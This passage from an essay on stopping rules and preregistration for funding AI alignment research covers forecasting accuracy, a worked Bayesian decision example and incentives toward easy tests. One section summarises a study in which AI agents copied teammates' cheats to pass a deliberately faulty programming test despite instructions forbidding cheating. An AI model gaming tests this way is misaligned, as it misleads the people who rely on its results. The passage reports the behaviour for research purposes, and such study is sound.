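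However, new decision-makers can make the opposite mistake and give up too early. A new bank manager can blame early losses on a predecessor, which makes it easy to write off a loan even if the borrower might have recovered. A new grantmaker may also want to make room for new projects.

A foundation could have the original grantmaker write up the evidence and a colleague make the decision. The colleague would benefit from the grantmaker's knowledge without having to defend the original choice. This is harder in alignment, where the colleague may know the grantees just as well.

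### How well people forecast research results

A funder can also ask people outside the project to predict its results. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to forecast how well various incentives would motivate people in an online typing task. The average forecast correlated at 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics with higher rank or more citations did no better than the others. A funder should therefore average several forecasts, which don't need to come from prominent academics.

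Forecasters can also tell, to some extent, which published findings will hold up. *Predicting Replicability* (Gordon and colleagues, 2021) combined four projects in which researchers traded bets on whether 103 findings would replicate. The market prices were right 73% of the time. That is useful, but a funder who cancelled projects based on such forecasts alone would make many mistakes.

AI models may help predict research results. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models and neuroscientists could tell a study's real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. Models have improved a great deal since then. But choosing between two written results is easier than predicting one from scratch, and a model asked about alignment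 research might share the researchers' assumptions.

Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, commissioned forecasts of how AI would do on several benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition problems, to be about 13% by June 2022, but it was about 50%. People who can predict the results of a psychology experiment may do badly in a field that changes this fast.

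Even an inaccurate forecast is a useful record of what people expected. If five outsiders gave a method a 70% chance of passing a test and it fails, it is hard to claim afterwards that everyone expected the failure. The funder can also ask the same forecasters to estimate the test's likelihood ratio.

### What alignment researchers already write down

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether AI agents learn to cheat from one another. The agents got programming problems in which one test was wrong, so an honest solution would always fail it. Their instructions prohibited cheating. Some agents could see a record of their teammates' work, including code that passed the faulty test by cheating.

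Before each experiment, Vaid wrote a protocol that fixed the sample size, the main outcome and the analysis code, and gave a prediction interval (a range of expected results) for each hypothesis. Predicting a range is riskier than predicting a direction. Someone who knew nothing about the subject would have an even chance of correctly guessing whether cheating would rise or fall, but only about a one-in-five chance of picking a 20-point range on a 100-point scale that contained the result.

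Vaid predicted that agents would copy a cheat because the record said it had been accepted. Acceptance did matter, since adding a line that said an audit had reversed it reduced copying from 96% to 68%. But 68% is still high, and 59 of 172 agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. Vaid therefore also considers a second explanation, that the record gives agents a method that works. The paper also includes results that don't fit simple contagion. For instance, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in the large networks all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem.

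The main weakness is that the protocols are in the project's own repository, which Vaid plans to release when the article is published. Until then, outsiders have to trust that the predictions were written before the results. The Cogitate team dealt with this by putting its plans on a public registry under an embargo, which gave them an independent date but kept them private until the team was ready.

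Navaie also used a public registry for the study of how alignment papers report evidence. Navaie intends to include the ten pilot papers in the final sample, which could be as small as thirty, so up to a third of the results would be known before the main study began. The coding rules were already fixed, which limits the problem, but it would be safer to report the new papers separately, as Cogitate did with its test data.

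These are all predictions about single studies. Public statements by laboratories or funders about what would make them end an agenda are much harder to find. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The date makes this easier to check than most such goals, but people could disagree about what counts as "most problems", and Amodei didn't say what Anthropic would do if it missed the goal. OpenAI's Superalignment team had a four-year deadline, also with no stated consequence for missing it. Google DeepMind's two-week limit on open-ended exploration is closer to a stopping rule, but it applies to a researcher's project rather than to the agenda.

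### A stopping rule worked through

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 50% chance that the lie-detector team's method works. Success would be worth 40 units, and continuing the work costs 10, where a unit could be a million pounds or anything else the funder can compare. If $p$ is the funder's confidence, continuing is worth $40p - 10$, so the funder should continue only if $p$ is above 25%, regardless of how much it has already spent.

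The team can run the severe and weak tests from the first section. A method that works fails either kind 10% of the time, while a useless one fails the severe test 80% of the time and the weak test 20%. Before any test, the funder can work out what to do after each result:

| Result | Confidence | Value of continuing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tests yet | 50% | +10 | Continue |
| One failed weak test | 33% | +3.3 | Continue |
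| Two failed weak tests, independent | 20% | −2 | Redirect |
| One failed severe test | 11% | −5.6 | Redirect |

To redirect means to move the people and money to another method.

The table assumes that the two weak tests are independent, but they may have failed for the same reason. If both used the same mislabelled examples, the second failure might tell the funder nothing new. Let $s$ be the chance that the second test simply repeats the result of the first. The likelihood ratio of the second failure is then

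$$\frac{s + 0.1(1 - s)}{s + 0.2(1 - s)}$$

| Chance that the second test repeats the first | Confidence after two failures | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | Redirect |
| 9% | 25% | Borderline |
| 50% | 31% | Continue |
| 100% | 33% | Continue |

The decision changes if there is more than about a one-in-eleven chance that the second test merely repeated the first. Few funders could estimate that chance so precisely, and a team that wants to keep its funding has a reason to claim that its failures shared a cause. Before the second test is run, the funder can ask the team to list what it has in common with the first.

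Paying for a more informative test would usually be better than arguing about $s$. Suppose the funder is 33% confident in the method after one weak failure, and the team could fix the labels and run a severe test before the funder commits the 10 units. The method would have a 43% chance of passing, and a pass would raise the funder's confidence to 69%. If it failed, the funder would stop. On average, this plan is worth 7.7 units before the cost of the test, compared with 3.3 for continuing without it, so the funder should be willing to pay up to 4.3 units for the test. Even at 20% confidence, where the funder would redirect the work under the rule, a severe test would be worth up to 3.8 units. A good rule should allow a cheap, decisive test before the work ends.

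The funder can also check how often a rule would end a sound agenda or keep a failed one. Redirecting after one failed severe test would end 10% of sound agendas and keep 20% of failed ones. Redirecting only after two failed weak tests would rarely stop any agenda, since it would end 1% of sound ones and keep 96% of failed ones.

Preventing an AI disaster may be worth far more than 40 units, but then the money could also do far more good in another agenda. The funder has to weigh continuing against what the best alternative would achieve. Raising only the value of success to 1,000 would lower the threshold to 1%, and almost no result would be bad enough to stop the work. If the value of both agendas goes up 25-fold, the threshold stays at 25%.

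### Easy tests and exploration

A team that will lose its funding after a failed test has a strong reason to choose an easy one. The stopping rule can't prevent this, but a funder can have someone else set the test. In the Cogitate study, each side had a reason to make sure its rival's predictions could fail. Similarly, a rival team could choose the lies used to test the lie detector.

The funder can also look at how often its grantees pass their preregistered tests. Haeffel (2022) points out in *Psychology needs to get tired of winning* that when nearly every published hypothesis succeeds, either all the theories are right or the literature is biased. Similarly, if grantees pass 96% of their tests, either the funder has chosen remarkably well or the tests are too easy. A low pass rate isn't a good target either, since a team could reach it by testing silly ideas.

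The other worry is that stopping rules discourage exploration. Researchers looking for something new often can't say what they will find, and Manso's argument for tolerating early failure applies to them. But they can explore without treating their findings as confirmed predictions. When Cogitate's planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the team tried another and found brief links with the prefrontal cortex. The team labelled this analysis exploratory, so readers know that the result fits GNWT but still needs a separate test.

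For exploratory grants, a funder could set a deadline for the team's first written prediction instead of requiring a particular result. A team might spend six months studying how models represent lies, with no penalty for dead ends, and then name one pattern it expects to find in a model it hasn't studied. If the team can't name one, the funder can still extend the grant, but it should record that it is paying for more exploration and not for a method that has started to work.
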